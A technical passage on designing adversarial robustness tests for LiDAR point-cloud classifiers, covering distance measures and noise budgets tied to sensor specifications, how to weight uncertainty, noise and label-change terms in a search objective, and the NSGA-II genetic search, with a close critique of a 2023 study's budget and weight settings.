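The noise budget determines which inputs the search can try, and therefore how to interpret a failure. A classifier that changes its answer when every point moves by one centimetre is fragile, but if the points move by half a metre, the object may no longer look like a car. A budget of "0.05" or "30%" means little without a distance measure and a unit.

### Five distance measures

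Let $\delta_i$ be the shift of point $i$, which is row $i$ of the table $\Delta$. The largest shift of any point is

$$D_{\max} = \max_i \|\delta_i\|_2, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_{i,x}^2+\delta_{i,y}^2+\delta_{i,z}^2}.$$

This limit is easy to enforce during a search. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) clips any displacement that exceeds it. Under a 2 cm cap, a point that has drifted 3 cm is pulled back along the same line to 2 cm from its starting position. The limit does not account for how many points moved. It also differs from a cap on each coordinate, since allowing 5 cm on every axis lets a point move 8.7 cm diagonally.

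The Euclidean length of the whole change combines all the shifts:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\delta_i\|_2^2}.$$

It misses how the change is spread over the points, and it grows with their number.

The number of points moved is $\sum_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is 1 if point $i$ moved and 0 if it stayed. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, used this count to look for the smallest set of points that could fool a classifier, and needed only about 4% of 1,024 points. The same sum can count added or removed points. It doesn't measure distance, so a one-millimetre shift counts as much as a one-metre shift.

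Once points appear or vanish, the two clouds no longer match point for point. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance therefore compare each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Let $d(p, X)$ be the distance from point $p$ to the nearest point of cloud $X$. For an original cloud $X$ and a perturbed cloud $X'$, Kim and colleagues define

$$D_C = \max\Big\{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{p \in X} d(p, X'),\; \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{p' \in X'} d(p', X)\Big\},$$

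$$D_H = \max\Big\{\max_{p \in X} d(p, X'),\; \max_{p' \in X'} d(p', X)\Big\}.$$

Because Chamfer distance ($D_C$) is an average, it can stay small even when one point is far out of place. Hausdorff distance ($D_H$) depends only on the worst point and doesn't measure how many others moved.

The table applies all five measures to a cloud of 1,024 points that lie at least 4 cm apart. In the second case, the outermost point moves straight outwards. In the third, two points that are three metres apart swap places in the list.

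| Measure | Every point moves 2 cm | One point moves 64 cm | Two points swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | 2 cm | 64 cm | 300 cm |
| Euclidean length | 64 cm | 64 cm | 424 cm |
| Points moved | 1,024 | 1 | 2 |
| Chamfer distance | 2 cm | 0.06 cm | 0 |
| Hausdorff distance | 2 cm | 64 cm | 0 |

Swapping the order of points doesn't change the shape, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are both zero. This is right for PointNet, which ignores point order, but not for a dense network whose output depends on it. Kim and colleagues note that duplicating existing points also leaves both distances at zero.

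Chamfer distance also has several definitions. *A Comprehensive Study* adds the two averages instead of taking the larger one, which can double the value. Gkillas and colleagues report Chamfer distances without a unit. For the detector SECOND on KITTI, the distance rises from 0.00403 to 0.01247 when the cap on each point's shift doubles from 5 to 10 cm. Unsquared distances would normally at most double, so this threefold rise suggests that they averaged squared distances. A Chamfer budget from another paper is therefore safe to use only with that paper's formula.

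### Limits per point and limits on the whole cloud

If each of $n$ points may move by up to $\varepsilon$, the whole change can have a length of up to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. For 1,024 points and a cap of 2 cm, that is $32 \times 0.02 = 0.64$ metres. A budget of 0.64 metres on the whole change allows every point to move 2 cm, but it also allows one point to move 64 cm while the rest stay still. A search may concentrate the movement in this way when shifting a few critical points has the most effect on the classifier.

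A fixed limit on the L2 norm of the whole perturbation is also looser for objects with few points. If the change is spread evenly, a limit of 0.64 metres allows each point to move 4 cm on an average KITTI car (253 points) and 18 cm on an average nuScenes pedestrian (12 points). Dividing the norm by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of points, gives the root-mean-square shift. Limiting this shift instead corrects for the number of points, but the whole change can still be concentrated in one point.

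Some papers mix up the two kinds of limit. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the same $\varepsilon$ as both the radius of a ball around the entire cloud and the maximum displacement of each point. With 1,024 points and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 cm, the per-point limit lets every point move up to 2 cm, while the whole-cloud limit lets each point move only about 0.6 mm if all points move equally.

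For LiDAR objects, a cap on how far each point can move is the better main limit, because its meaning does not change with the number of points and a tester can compare it directly with sensor error. The tester can also limit how many points move, to find out whether a failure depends on a few of them.

### Converting back to metres

Many classifiers rescale each object before processing it. If the preprocessing divides all coordinates by the distance $s$ from the object's centre to its furthest point, a shift in metres is

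$$\delta_{\text{metres}} = s \times \delta_{\text{rescaled}}.$$

For a car 4.5 metres long, $s$ is about 2.5 metres, so a shift of 0.02 in rescaled units is 5 cm. The same shift is about 2 cm on a pedestrian and 11 cm on a ten-metre truck. A single cap in rescaled units is therefore several times looser for trucks than for people, although the sensor's error does not depend on the object's size. The scale factor $s$ also varies within a class, since a car seen from behind may show little more than its width.

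Kim and colleagues instead scaled their ModelNet40 shapes to fit a unit cube. If a 4.5-metre car spans the full length of that cube, 0.02 units equals 9 cm. Converting a budget for these digital shapes to metres requires assuming a real size for the object.

The simplest remedy is to apply the cap in metres and let the classifier rescale the perturbed cloud as it would any other input. This also shows how one stray point affects the rest of the cloud. Moving a car's outermost point 64 cm outwards raises $s$ from about 2.5 to 3.2 metres, so the rest of the car shrinks by a fifth in the classifier's input. A cap of a few centimetres keeps this effect small.

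Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari deliberately set a budget relative to each object. They perturbed 25% or 50% of its points and, at the lowest perturbation level, capped random shifts at 1% of the diagonal of its bounding box, which is about 5 cm for a car and 2 cm for a pedestrian. At the next two levels, the only limit was the object's centre, so points could move much further. The detectors' failures above the lowest level therefore reflect larger shifts as well as better-chosen directions, which makes them weaker evidence against random noise tests than they first appear.

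### Budgets from sensor specifications

A classifier should not change its answer because of normal sensor error. Pham, Yang and Yang (2025), in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, built SORBET, a test framework for detectors, on this principle. They cite distance accuracies of up to 2 cm for the Velodyne HDL-32E, 5 cm for the Velodyne HDL-64E and 10 cm for the Ouster OS2. They cap the combined shift in x, y and z at the smallest of these, 2 cm, reasoning that any effect would be stronger with larger shifts.

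The manufacturers' data sheets mostly give errors smaller than 5 cm. Velodyne lists a typical accuracy of ±2 cm in both *HDL-32E* (2018) and *HDL-64E S3*. The 5 cm figure comes from a user's manual for the HDL-64E, according to an earlier version of the SORBET paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024). Ouster's *OS2 data sheet* (2020) gives ±3 cm for matt surfaces and ±10 cm for retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, as many number plates and road signs do. The better-supported figure for most points on a car is therefore 2 or 3 cm.

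Single measurements can be further off than these figures suggest. Ouster's *OS0 rev7 datasheet* defines accuracy as the error in the mean of 100 measurements of a static target. Averaging removes most of the random scatter, which the datasheet lists separately as precision (one standard deviation). For the OS2, precision starts at ±2 cm, according to Ouster's *OS2 Long-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar*. If the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about a third of single measurements are off by more than 2 cm and one in twenty by more than 4 cm. According to a footnote in Velodyne's *VLP-16-HI-RES*, the sensor's typical accuracy was measured against a wall and varies with range, temperature and reflectivity. A 2 cm cap is therefore modest for errors in distance.

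A limit based on distance error is more generous for sideways shifts, because distance errors run along the laser beam. Ouster gives the OS2's angular accuracy as ±0.01 degrees, or less than 1 cm at 50 metres. Some attacks, such as *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), therefore move points only along their beams. Random errors also differ from point to point, whereas a search coordinates all the shifts, so the whole pattern may be very unlikely even if each shift is within the sensor's specification. SORBET includes one coordinated error that hardware could plausibly cause. It moves all the selected points of an object 2 cm in the same direction to imitate faults such as poor calibration.

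The budget can also grow with distance. For errors caused by the way surfaces scatter light, SORBET shifts an object's points by

$$f(d) = \begin{cases} \pm 2.5 \text{ cm} & d \le 30 \text{ m} \\ \pm 4 \text{ cm} & 30 < d \le 60 \text{ m} \\ \pm 8 \text{ cm} & d > 60 \text{ m,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the object's distance from the car. Pham and colleagues took these values from the OS2's precision on dark surfaces. In the 2024 version, they say that they could find no experiment that measured the effect itself. The rule is still a useful template, provided that the tester has kept each object's distance from the sensor.

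LiDAR-SHIELD, the framework of Gkillas and colleagues, caps each point's shift at 5, 7 or 10 cm, which is 2.5 to 5 times the main SORBET cap. It also uses gradients to choose the most harmful shifts, while SORBET draws them at random. A failure at 10 cm shows that a deliberate change can defeat the model, but it is little evidence of how the model handles ordinary sensor error on a matt surface. A failure at 2 cm is more worrying because a shift of that size is within the sensor's normal range.

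### Missing and extra points

Removing or adding points needs a separate budget, because the causes are different. *A Comprehensive Study* lists dark surfaces, fog and dirt on the sensor as reasons for missing points, and pulses from other cars' LiDARs as a source of extra ones.

SORBET models a change of surface colour. To imitate a change from white to black, it removes a random 60% of an object's points. For blue to white, it copies a sample of 67% of the points and adds the copies with shifts of up to 2 cm. An average KITTI car with 253 points would have about 101 after the removal or 423 after the addition, and a 12-point pedestrian would have about 5 or 20. Pham and colleagues took the percentages from experiments by Sequeira and others, but the 2024 version describes them as assumptions because the number of points for each colour was not available. The percentages are reasonable to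 test, but they are not measured limits.

A budget of 60% deletion allows much more harm when a search chooses the points. Black paint removes points regardless of their importance to the classifier, whereas a search would start with the critical ones. A tester who wants to imitate a colour change should therefore delete points at random, and use a much smaller budget for targeted deletion.

SORBET also removes one point in 10,000, which matches the false positive rate that Ouster lists for the OS2. A false positive is a point that should not exist, so adding stray points would imitate the error more directly than removing points does. At that rate, only about one in 40 average KITTI cars would contain a stray point.

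A percentage budget also depends on whether it is a share of the points in the whole scan or of those on the object. Gkillas and colleagues remove 0.5 to 1.5% of the points in a scan. A KITTI scan has at least 100,000 points according to Pham and colleagues, so even 0.5% is at least 500 points, about twice as many as an average car has. A classifier test should state the budget as both a number of points and a share of the object's own points.

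### The 30% budget in the 2023 study

Unal and colleagues write their budget as a limit on distance,

$$\|\text{noise}\| < \varepsilon,$$

and define $\varepsilon$ as the maximum distance between the original input and the perturbed one. They then set it to "30% of the training dataset", which is not a distance. In their results, they say that they appended adversarial inputs to the dataset "by the allocated percentage of the noise budget". That reads like a number of samples to add, equal to 30% of the training set. If so, the paper gives no limit on how far points could move.

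Other readings do give a limit, but the limits differ widely. The value might be 0.30 in the units of the coordinates. If those are metres and the norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, each point of a 253-point car could move about 2 cm, or one point alone could move 30 cm. If the norm is the largest shift of any point, every point could move 30 cm. Or the budget might be 30% of the Euclidean length of the input. For a centred car whose points lie about 1.5 metres from its centre, this allows shifts of 45 cm per point. If the coordinates are still measured from the sensor and the car is 20 metres away, it allows 6 metres per point.

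These interpretations range from ordinary sensor error to a shift that moves a car into another lane, and the paper does not give enough information to choose between them. Unal and colleagues include the noise size in the formula their search minimises, so the actual perturbations may have been well below the limit, but they do not report those sizes either. Their results therefore cannot show how robust the classifier is to noise of 2 cm, 10 cm or any other size, and nobody can repeat the test at the same strength.

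### Several budgets and a curve

No single budget suits every purpose, so a tester should run the search at several and plot the label-change rate against the cap. Caps of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 cm per point would cover typical sensor accuracy and the range used in LiDAR-SHIELD. In Gkillas and colleagues' results on KITTI, SECOND kept 91% of its detection score at 5 cm but only 65% at 10 cm, a drop that testing only at 5 cm would miss. A second curve can show the effect of removing a growing share of the object's points. Each class needs its own pair of curves, because a pedestrian has so few points. Plotting random shifts at the same caps shows how much of the harm comes from the search rather than from noise alone.

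A correct curve never falls as the budget grows, because every input allowed at 2 cm is also allowed at 5 cm. If it does fall, the search has missed something. Gkillas and colleagues found such a case when they injected points into KITTI scans. The SECOND detector kept 65% of its score when the points could move up to 0.5 metres, but 71% when they could move up to 0.7 metres. They suggest that the points moved away from the most influential places under the larger budget. But that budget also allowed the smaller moves, so the better score reflects a weaker search, not a more robust detector. Starting each search with the best candidates from the next smaller budget prevents this.

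The written budget should state every limit explicitly, for example, "Each point may move up to 2 cm in any direction, measured in metres before rescaling, and no points may be added or removed." Reporting the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances of the inputs the search found, with the formulas for both, shows how much of the budget the search used.

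## Writing the objective and weighing its terms

Within the noise budget, the search needs a rule for ranking one candidate above another, and the objective is that rule. Unal and colleagues combine their three goals into one number, which the search makes as small as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\; \frac{\alpha}{U(x+\Delta)} \;+\; \|\Delta\| \;+\; \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\hat y = y], \qquad \|\Delta\| < \varepsilon.$$

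The first term shrinks as the classifier's uncertainty $U$ grows. The second is the size of the noise, with a weight fixed at 1. In the third, $\mathbf{1}[\hat y = y]$ is 1 if the predicted label $\hat y$ matches the true label $y$ and 0 otherwise, so a candidate that doesn't change the label gets a penalty of $\beta$.

The formula printed by Unal and colleagues evaluates uncertainty at the clean input $x$, whereas this one uses $x+\Delta$. Read literally, their version would make the first term the same for every candidate, so it could not affect the choice. The method is meant to raise uncertainty, so they must mean the perturbed input. They also describe $\beta$ as multiplying the number of incorrect predictions, but their formula penalises correct ones. The formula is right, because the search minimises the objective.

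Dividing by the uncertainty makes the score much more sensitive to changes in variance when the variance is small. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, raising the variance from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the score by 300, while raising it from 0.020 to 0.021 lowers it by only 1.4. The search is therefore very strongly biased against confident mistakes, since one with a variance of 0.001 scores at least 600 and ranks behind almost any undecided candidate. If all the dropout runs agree exactly, the variance is zero and the score is undefined, so the implementation needs a small constant in the denominator.

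The label term is all or nothing. A car with scores of 0.51 for car and 0.49 for truck pays the same penalty as one with 0.99 for car, so this term gives the search no direction until the label flips. Many attacks on point clouds use a graded term instead. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, both minimise

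$$\max\big(z_y - \max_{c\neq y} z_c + \kappa,\; 0\big),$$

where $z_c$ is the raw number for class $c$ before the softmax. With $\kappa$ at zero, narrowing the lead of "car" over "truck" from 0.9 to 0.2 counts as progress although the label has not changed. A positive $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the wrong class leads by that margin, which is one way to look for the confident errors that the 2023 objective tends to reject.

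### How the unit of uncertainty picks the winner

Suppose both weights are 0.6 and the search must choose between two candidates. Candidate A has a noise size of 0.3 and an unchanged label. Candidate B has a noise size of 0.2 and a changed label, but the classifier is slightly less uncertain about it. Most testers would prefer B because it is a real failure with a smaller perturbation. The table gives both candidates' scores under three measures of uncertainty.

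| Measure of uncertainty | Value for A | Value for B | Score of A | Score of B | Search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean variance | 0.020 | 0.018 | 30.9 | 33.5 | A |
| Square root of the mean variance | 0.141 | 0.134 | 5.1 | 4.7 | B |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 0.59 | B |

With variance, A's score is $0.6/0.020 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 30.9$, and the first term contributes 30 of it. With entropy, the first term is only 0.375, so the label penalty determines the winner. The square root in the middle row also changes the winner, even though it adds no information and does not change which candidate is more uncertain.

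The formula also gives the price of a label change. If A and B had equal noise, their scores would tie when

$$U_B = \frac{U_A}{1 + (\beta/\alpha)\,U_A}.$$

With equal weights and a variance of 0.020 for A, B ties at 0.0196, so a label change makes up for a loss of only 2% in variance. With entropy instead, and a value of 1.60 for A, B ties at 0.62, so a label change makes up for a loss of more than 60%. In the earlier example of a score with four equally likely values, the variance estimated from 50 dropout runs was typically off by 12%. An error of that size moves A's score by about 3.6, six times the reward for changing the label. When the objective uses variance, random error in the dropout runs can easily affect the search more than whether the classifier is wrong.

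Adjusting the weights does not easily fix this. Unal and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each between 0.1 and 0.9. A beats B in 14 combinations with variance, but B beats A in all 16 with entropy. In this example, the unit affects the ranking more than any choice of weights in the range they tested.

The unit of the noise matters too. If the noise sizes of 0.3 and 0.2 are in metres, converting them to 30 and 20 centimetres gives A a score of 60.6 and B a score of 53.3 under variance, so B wins. The number of points also matters when the noise size is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving every point by 2 cm gives a noise size of 0.32 m for a car with 253 points but only 0.07 m for a pedestrian with 12, so the same pair of weights gives different trade-offs for different classes.

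The uncertainty values in the 2023 study are too large to be the variances it describes, so readers cannot tell whether the search behaved as in the first or last row of the table.

### The 16 weight settings

For each pair of weights, Unal and colleagues generated inputs, retrained the dense network on them and measured its accuracy. The brackets give the change from the base model in percentage points.

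| | $\beta = 0.9$ | $\beta = 0.6$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.68 (+7.3) | 0.67 (+5.9) | 0.69 (+8) | 0.62 (+1.53) |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.68 (+7.33) | **0.73 (+12)** | 0.61 (−0.27) | 0.65 (+4.06) |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.60 (−0.59) | 0.71 (+9.74) | 0.60 (−0.64) | 0.69 (+8.16) |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.72 (+11) | 0.63 (+2.01) | 0.52 (−9.36) | 0.61 (+0.08) |

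Accuracy ranges from 0.52 to 0.73, and four settings make the model less accurate than the base model. Unal and colleagues recommend 0.6 for both weights. They give the base model's accuracy as 0.62, but the changes in the table imply about 0.61, so the best gain is closer to 11 points when measured from the stated figure.

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$, which they also list for each setting, does not determine the result. It is 1 in all four settings on the table's diagonal, yet the changes are 7.3, 12, −0.64 and 0.08 points. Since the noise term always has a weight of 1, lowering $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together increases the relative weight of noise. A label change can offset up to 0.9 units of extra noise when both are 0.9, but only 0.1 units when both are 0.1.

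This explanation holds only if the noise term influenced the search. If $U$ was a variance of about 0.02, the uncertainty term was at least 5 even with $\alpha$ at 0.1, far above any plausible noise size in metres. The search would then have selected much the same inputs in all four settings, and most of the 12.6-point spread between them would have to be due to chance.

Chance could well explain the rest of the table too. A network's accuracy varies between training runs, and the genetic search and dropout are both random, but Unal and colleagues report no repeated runs. Results also differ sharply between neighbouring settings. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, lowering $\beta$ step by step gives 11, 2.01, −9.36 and 0.08 points, and there is no obvious reason why a weight of 0.3 should do harm when 0.6 and 0.1 do not.

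The best result, 12 points, is not exceptional either, since luck alone could produce it. The 16 changes average 4.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.6. If the weights had no effect and the changes were random draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the best of 16 would typically be about 14 points, or about 13 without the outlier of −9.36. Some of the spread could still come from the weights, and running each setting five or ten times would separate their effect from luck.

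Picking the best of 16 weight settings also inflates the main reported result if the choice and the final score use the same data. Unal and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing weights.

The table reports scores for the retrained model rather than the test inputs, so even repeated runs would not show a tester how well each setting exposes failures. It omits the label-change rate, noise size and uncertainty of the inputs that each setting produced. A setting could be excellent at exposing failures and still produce inputs that help little in training, or it could distort objects so badly that training on them harms the model. Such distortion might explain the drop of 9.36 points, but the table does not include the data needed to confirm it.

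### Putting the terms on one scale

The most direct remedy is to divide each term by a reference value, so that all three run from roughly 0 to 1 before any weights apply:

$$a\left(1-\frac{U(x+\Delta)}{U_{\max}}\right) + b\,\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\varepsilon} + c\cdot\mathbf{1}[\hat y = y].$$

For nine classes, $U_{\max}$ is 8/81 for mean variance and 2.20 nats for entropy. With a noise budget of 0.4 and all three weights at 1, candidate A scores 2.55 and B scores 1.32 under variance. Under entropy, A scores 2.02 and B scores 0.79. B now has the better (lower) score under both measures.

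Theoretical maxima are crude reference values, however. If the variances in a real search lie between 0.010 and 0.030, the first term varies only between 0.90 and 0.70, while the noise term can vary over its whole range. A better reference is the range that each term actually covers in a short trial search on a few dozen objects. Extreme values need trimming first, since a single outlier would widen the range and shrink the differences among all the other candidates.

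Hand-set weights can serve the same purpose, with mixed success. Chen and colleagues choose which groups of points to move by a score that rewards a fall in the classifier's loss and subtracts $\lambda$ times a distortion. The distortion is 1,000 times the Chamfer distance plus 100 times the Hausdorff distance plus 0.1 times the Euclidean length of the change. Without these factors, the length would be much larger than the other two terms. However, in their finished attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40 shapes, the weighted terms calculated from the average values are about 0.08, 0.72 and 0.02, so the Hausdorff distance makes up nearly nine-tenths of the total.

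A third option is to let the weights change during the search. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked driving models that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration, and tried to disturb both outputs with one perturbation. At each step, their method divides each goal's current loss by its initial value, which removes the unit. It then shifts weight towards the goal that has made less progress, accounting for how strongly each goal's gradient already affects the perturbation, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

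On seven real driving videos, equal fixed weights produced an average speed error of 1.1 km/h and an average steering error of 3.1 degrees. Adaptive weights raised these to 11.0 km/h and 3.5 degrees. The researchers ran each experiment five times and tested the differences statistically, a step missing from the 2023 table. Adaptive weights did significantly better in 30 of 42 comparisons.

The scheme would need changes to work on LiDAR objects. It requires gradients, and it divides by each goal's initial loss, which is zero for perturbation size. It is also designed for equal progress on every goal. That suits two kinds of failure that matter equally, but perturbation size is something to keep small, and a tester has no reason to want it to improve at the same rate as the failure. *UniAda* limits size with a fixed cap instead of including it among the weighted goals.

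Recent work on point clouds mostly adapts other parts of the search. Chen and colleagues give each point its own weight, so that points with larger gradients move further, and adjust the step size for each object according to how quickly the loss falls. Ren and colleagues, whose data come from event cameras (sensors that record changes in brightness as separate points in space and time), periodically shrink the step for an object once its attack succeeds and enlarge it while the attack fails. These changes affect the search's efficiency, but someone still has to choose the weight that balances failure against distortion.

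### Searching for a single weight

Xiang and colleagues choose that weight automatically. They minimise

$$f(x') + \lambda\, D(x, x'),$$

where $f$ measures how far the perturbed cloud $x'$ is from the wrong class they want, $D$ is the distance from the original and $\lambda$ is the weight on that distance. If $\lambda$ is too small, the search accepts an obvious distortion. If it is too large, the search keeps the cloud nearly intact and the attack fails. The useful values lie just below the point of failure.

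They find that point by binary search. Suppose $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 80. The first attempt, at 40, fails to produce the wrong label, so the next uses 20, which succeeds with a noise size of 0.31. Raising $\lambda$ to 30 also succeeds and reduces the noise to 0.27, but 35 fails, so the next attempt lies between 30 and 35. After ten rounds the remaining interval is less than 0.1 wide. The method records every success and returns the one with the smallest perturbation.

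This solves the unit problem for a single trade-off. If someone switches from metres to centimetres, the best $\lambda$ becomes a hundred times smaller, and the search can find it if its starting range is wide enough. The search also adapts the weight to each object. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the average noise size was 0.09 for the easiest pair of original and target classes and 0.47 for the hardest, so no single weight would have suited both.

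This approach is still in use. *Less Is More* (December 2025) uses ten rounds of binary search, and Ren and colleagues run a separate search for each sample. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) also uses one weight, to balance missed detections against whether someone could build the object.

Binary search over $\lambda$ has two drawbacks for a method like that of Unal and colleagues. First, every round is a complete search, so ten rounds of the genetic search in the earlier example, which needed 500,000 network runs per object, would take five million. Second, a random search can fail by chance at a workable $\lambda$, and one such failure sends all later rounds into the wrong half of the interval.

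The second is that binary search sets only one weight. When Xiang and colleagues added clusters of points, they needed a further weight to balance the size of a cluster against its distance from the object, and they fixed it at 0.1, or 0.2 for miniature objects. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) likewise search for an overall weight on distortion but fix the weights of the terms within it, at 0.1 for Hausdorff distance and 1 for changes in local curvature. The 2023 objective has two free weights, so a tester would have to fix one by judgement or search a grid of values.

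Weights that suit one model may also fail on another. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), a study of image classifiers, found that models trained on adversarial examples often need a higher weight on the misclassification term. If a tester compares a network before and after retraining but keeps $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at values tuned for the original, the search may be weaker against the retrained network and make it look more robust than it is.

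*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a more efficient way to adjust the weight. The older method solves the whole problem repeatedly, with larger and larger penalties, until the result satisfies the constraint. An augmented Lagrangian method solves each round only approximately, then updates the weight for the next round based on how much the result still violates the constraint. This method is mainly useful to testers with access to gradients.

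### Using a limit instead of a penalty

A tester who already has a noise budget may not need to weigh noise in the objective. They can search for the worst failure within the budget and treat all permitted perturbations as equally acceptable. Gkillas and colleagues do this in LiDAR-SHIELD, where their attack on segmentation models maximises the loss under a cap on the perturbation. The 2023 objective has both a limit and a penalty.

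Wen and colleagues present the penalty and the limit as equivalent ways of writing the problem, which is true for simple problems when the weight matches the limit. But the matching weight differs from object to object, and some candidates have no matching weight. Suppose a search has found three candidates, where lower is better in both columns.

| Candidate | Noise size | Score for the true class |
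|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 1.0 | 0 |

If noise has a weight of $w$ and the class score has a weight of $1-w$, P has a total of $1-w$, R has $w$ and Q has 0.6. Whatever $w$ is, either P or R has a total of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects Q. Minimizing the class score with noise limited to 0.6 instead excludes R and selects Q. Classifiers have irregular boundaries between classes, so such cases are likely in practice.

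Limits on noise are also easy to enforce. The 2018 study on decoupling direction and norm points out that finding the worst input within a fixed region is easier than finding the closest adversarial input. A search can pull an oversized perturbation back inside the region, but there is no comparable way to push an input directly across a class boundary.

*Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) caps how far any point can move but argues that this alone cannot keep the change imperceptible, so it adds a penalty on Chamfer distance with a weight between 0 and 10. The penalty makes sense for an attacker who wants to avoid notice. But for a tester who bases a cap of 2 cm per point on the sensor's own error, a smaller perturbation is not a better test, and the penalty mainly diverts the optimization from finding failures.

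Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a distortion penalty adds little once a cap and careful steps are in place. Without the penalty, their attack on PointNet changed the label of every ModelNet40 shape with an average noise size of 0.18. Adding point-group selection, which includes the penalty, lowered this to 0.16. On another network, DGCNN, varying $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.5 barely changed success or distortion.

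Setting a single limit on perturbation size does not reveal the smallest perturbation that causes each failure, but running the search at several limits gives an estimate. If the search finds no failure for an object at a limit of 2 cm but finds one at 3 cm, the estimated minimum for that object is between the two.

### Putting the label change first

Even with noise capped, uncertainty and label change still compete. A tester who mainly wants failures can rank the goals instead of weighing them. Any candidate with a changed label then beats any candidate without one, and uncertainty or noise size only breaks ties. B therefore beats A whichever unit is used. While no candidate has a changed label, the search can rank candidates by how far the true class leads, so it still has a direction.

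*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) takes this order further by starting the optimization from a point cloud that is already misclassified. The attack uses only the predicted class, without scores or gradients. It blends the original object with one from another class until the prediction changes, then moves the blended cloud along the class boundary and back towards the original while keeping the label wrong. In tests on PointNet, the adversarial clouds had a Hausdorff distance of 0.0123 and a Chamfer distance of 0.0011 from the originals, compared with 0.0175 and 0.0064 for the gradient-based method of Wen and colleagues.

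Such a search needs no weight between failure and noise, because it treats failure as a constraint and minimizes only noise. It starts far outside any sensible noise budget, where a car blended with a truck may really look like a truck, so the classifier may not have made a mistake. Only results within the budget can count as test inputs. If the search never brings an object's blend within the budget, the object has passed this particular search.

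Putting the label first also discards the objects that the 2023 method was designed to find, which the classifier still labels correctly but only by a narrow margin. These objects may be valuable in retraining, but this rule ranks them below every misclassified candidate.

### Keeping the goals separate

The remaining option is to keep the goals separate. The search then keeps a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal without doing worse on another. NSGA-II, which Unal and colleagues use, was designed for this. However, their formula adds the three goals into a single number before NSGA-II ranks the candidates, which makes little use of what distinguishes the algorithm from an ordinary genetic algorithm. Keeping the goals separate would remove the need for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

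*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that change or preserve a network's response. It keeps its goals separate, noting that weighted sums often need fine tuning to stop one goal from dominating. When generating adversarial images, it picks at random among candidates on the same front so the search does not settle too early on one type of attack.

The choice of unit matters much less under this approach, because the search compares variance only with variance and noise only with noise. Replacing variance with its square root leaves the front unchanged, but replacing it with entropy can change the front, because one candidate can have higher variance but lower entropy than another.

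A search with separate goals still needs limits. The unperturbed object is always on the front because it has zero noise, and without a cap the front can extend to perturbations that destroy the object. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) therefore combines three goals with a hard limit on how far each pixel may change. One goal is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, which gives the search a gradual signal, whereas the 2023 formula gives only a yes or no.

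The tester still has to choose from the front, but can first see what each choice gives up. Candidates A and B would both be on the front, since A has higher uncertainty and B has less noise and a changed label. The tester can record B as a failure and keep A as a near miss for retraining.

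## Searching for the perturbation

Perturbing an average KITTI car means choosing 759 numbers, which is too many to try every combination. A genetic search creates new candidates by recombining the best ones found so far, while a gradient search calculates which way to move each point. Unal and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II.

### NSGA-II step by step

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed NSGA-II for problems with several goals. It keeps a population of candidates, each of which is here a table of shifts for the same object. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A generation has five steps:

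1. **Choosing parents.** The algorithm draws two candidates at random, keeps the better one as a parent and repeats this until it has enough parents.
2. **Crossover.** It combines two parents. For example, a child may take the shifts of points 1 to 100 from one parent and the remaining shifts from the other.
3. **Mutation.** It changes some of the child's shifts at random.
4. **Sorting into fronts.** It pools the parents with an equal number of children. The candidates that nobody dominates form the first front. It sets these aside, and the candidates that nobody dominates among the rest form the second front, and so on.
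5. **Survival.** It fills the next population front by front. If a front does not fit completely, the candidates in its least crowded parts survive.

Because parents compete with their children, a good candidate does not disappear merely because its children are worse. This property is known as elitism.

To measure crowding, the algorithm sorts a front by one goal at a time. With $f_m$ as the value on goal $m$, the crowding distance of candidate $i$ is

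$$d_i = \sum_m \frac{f_m(\text{next candidate}) - f_m(\text{previous candidate})}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}}.$$

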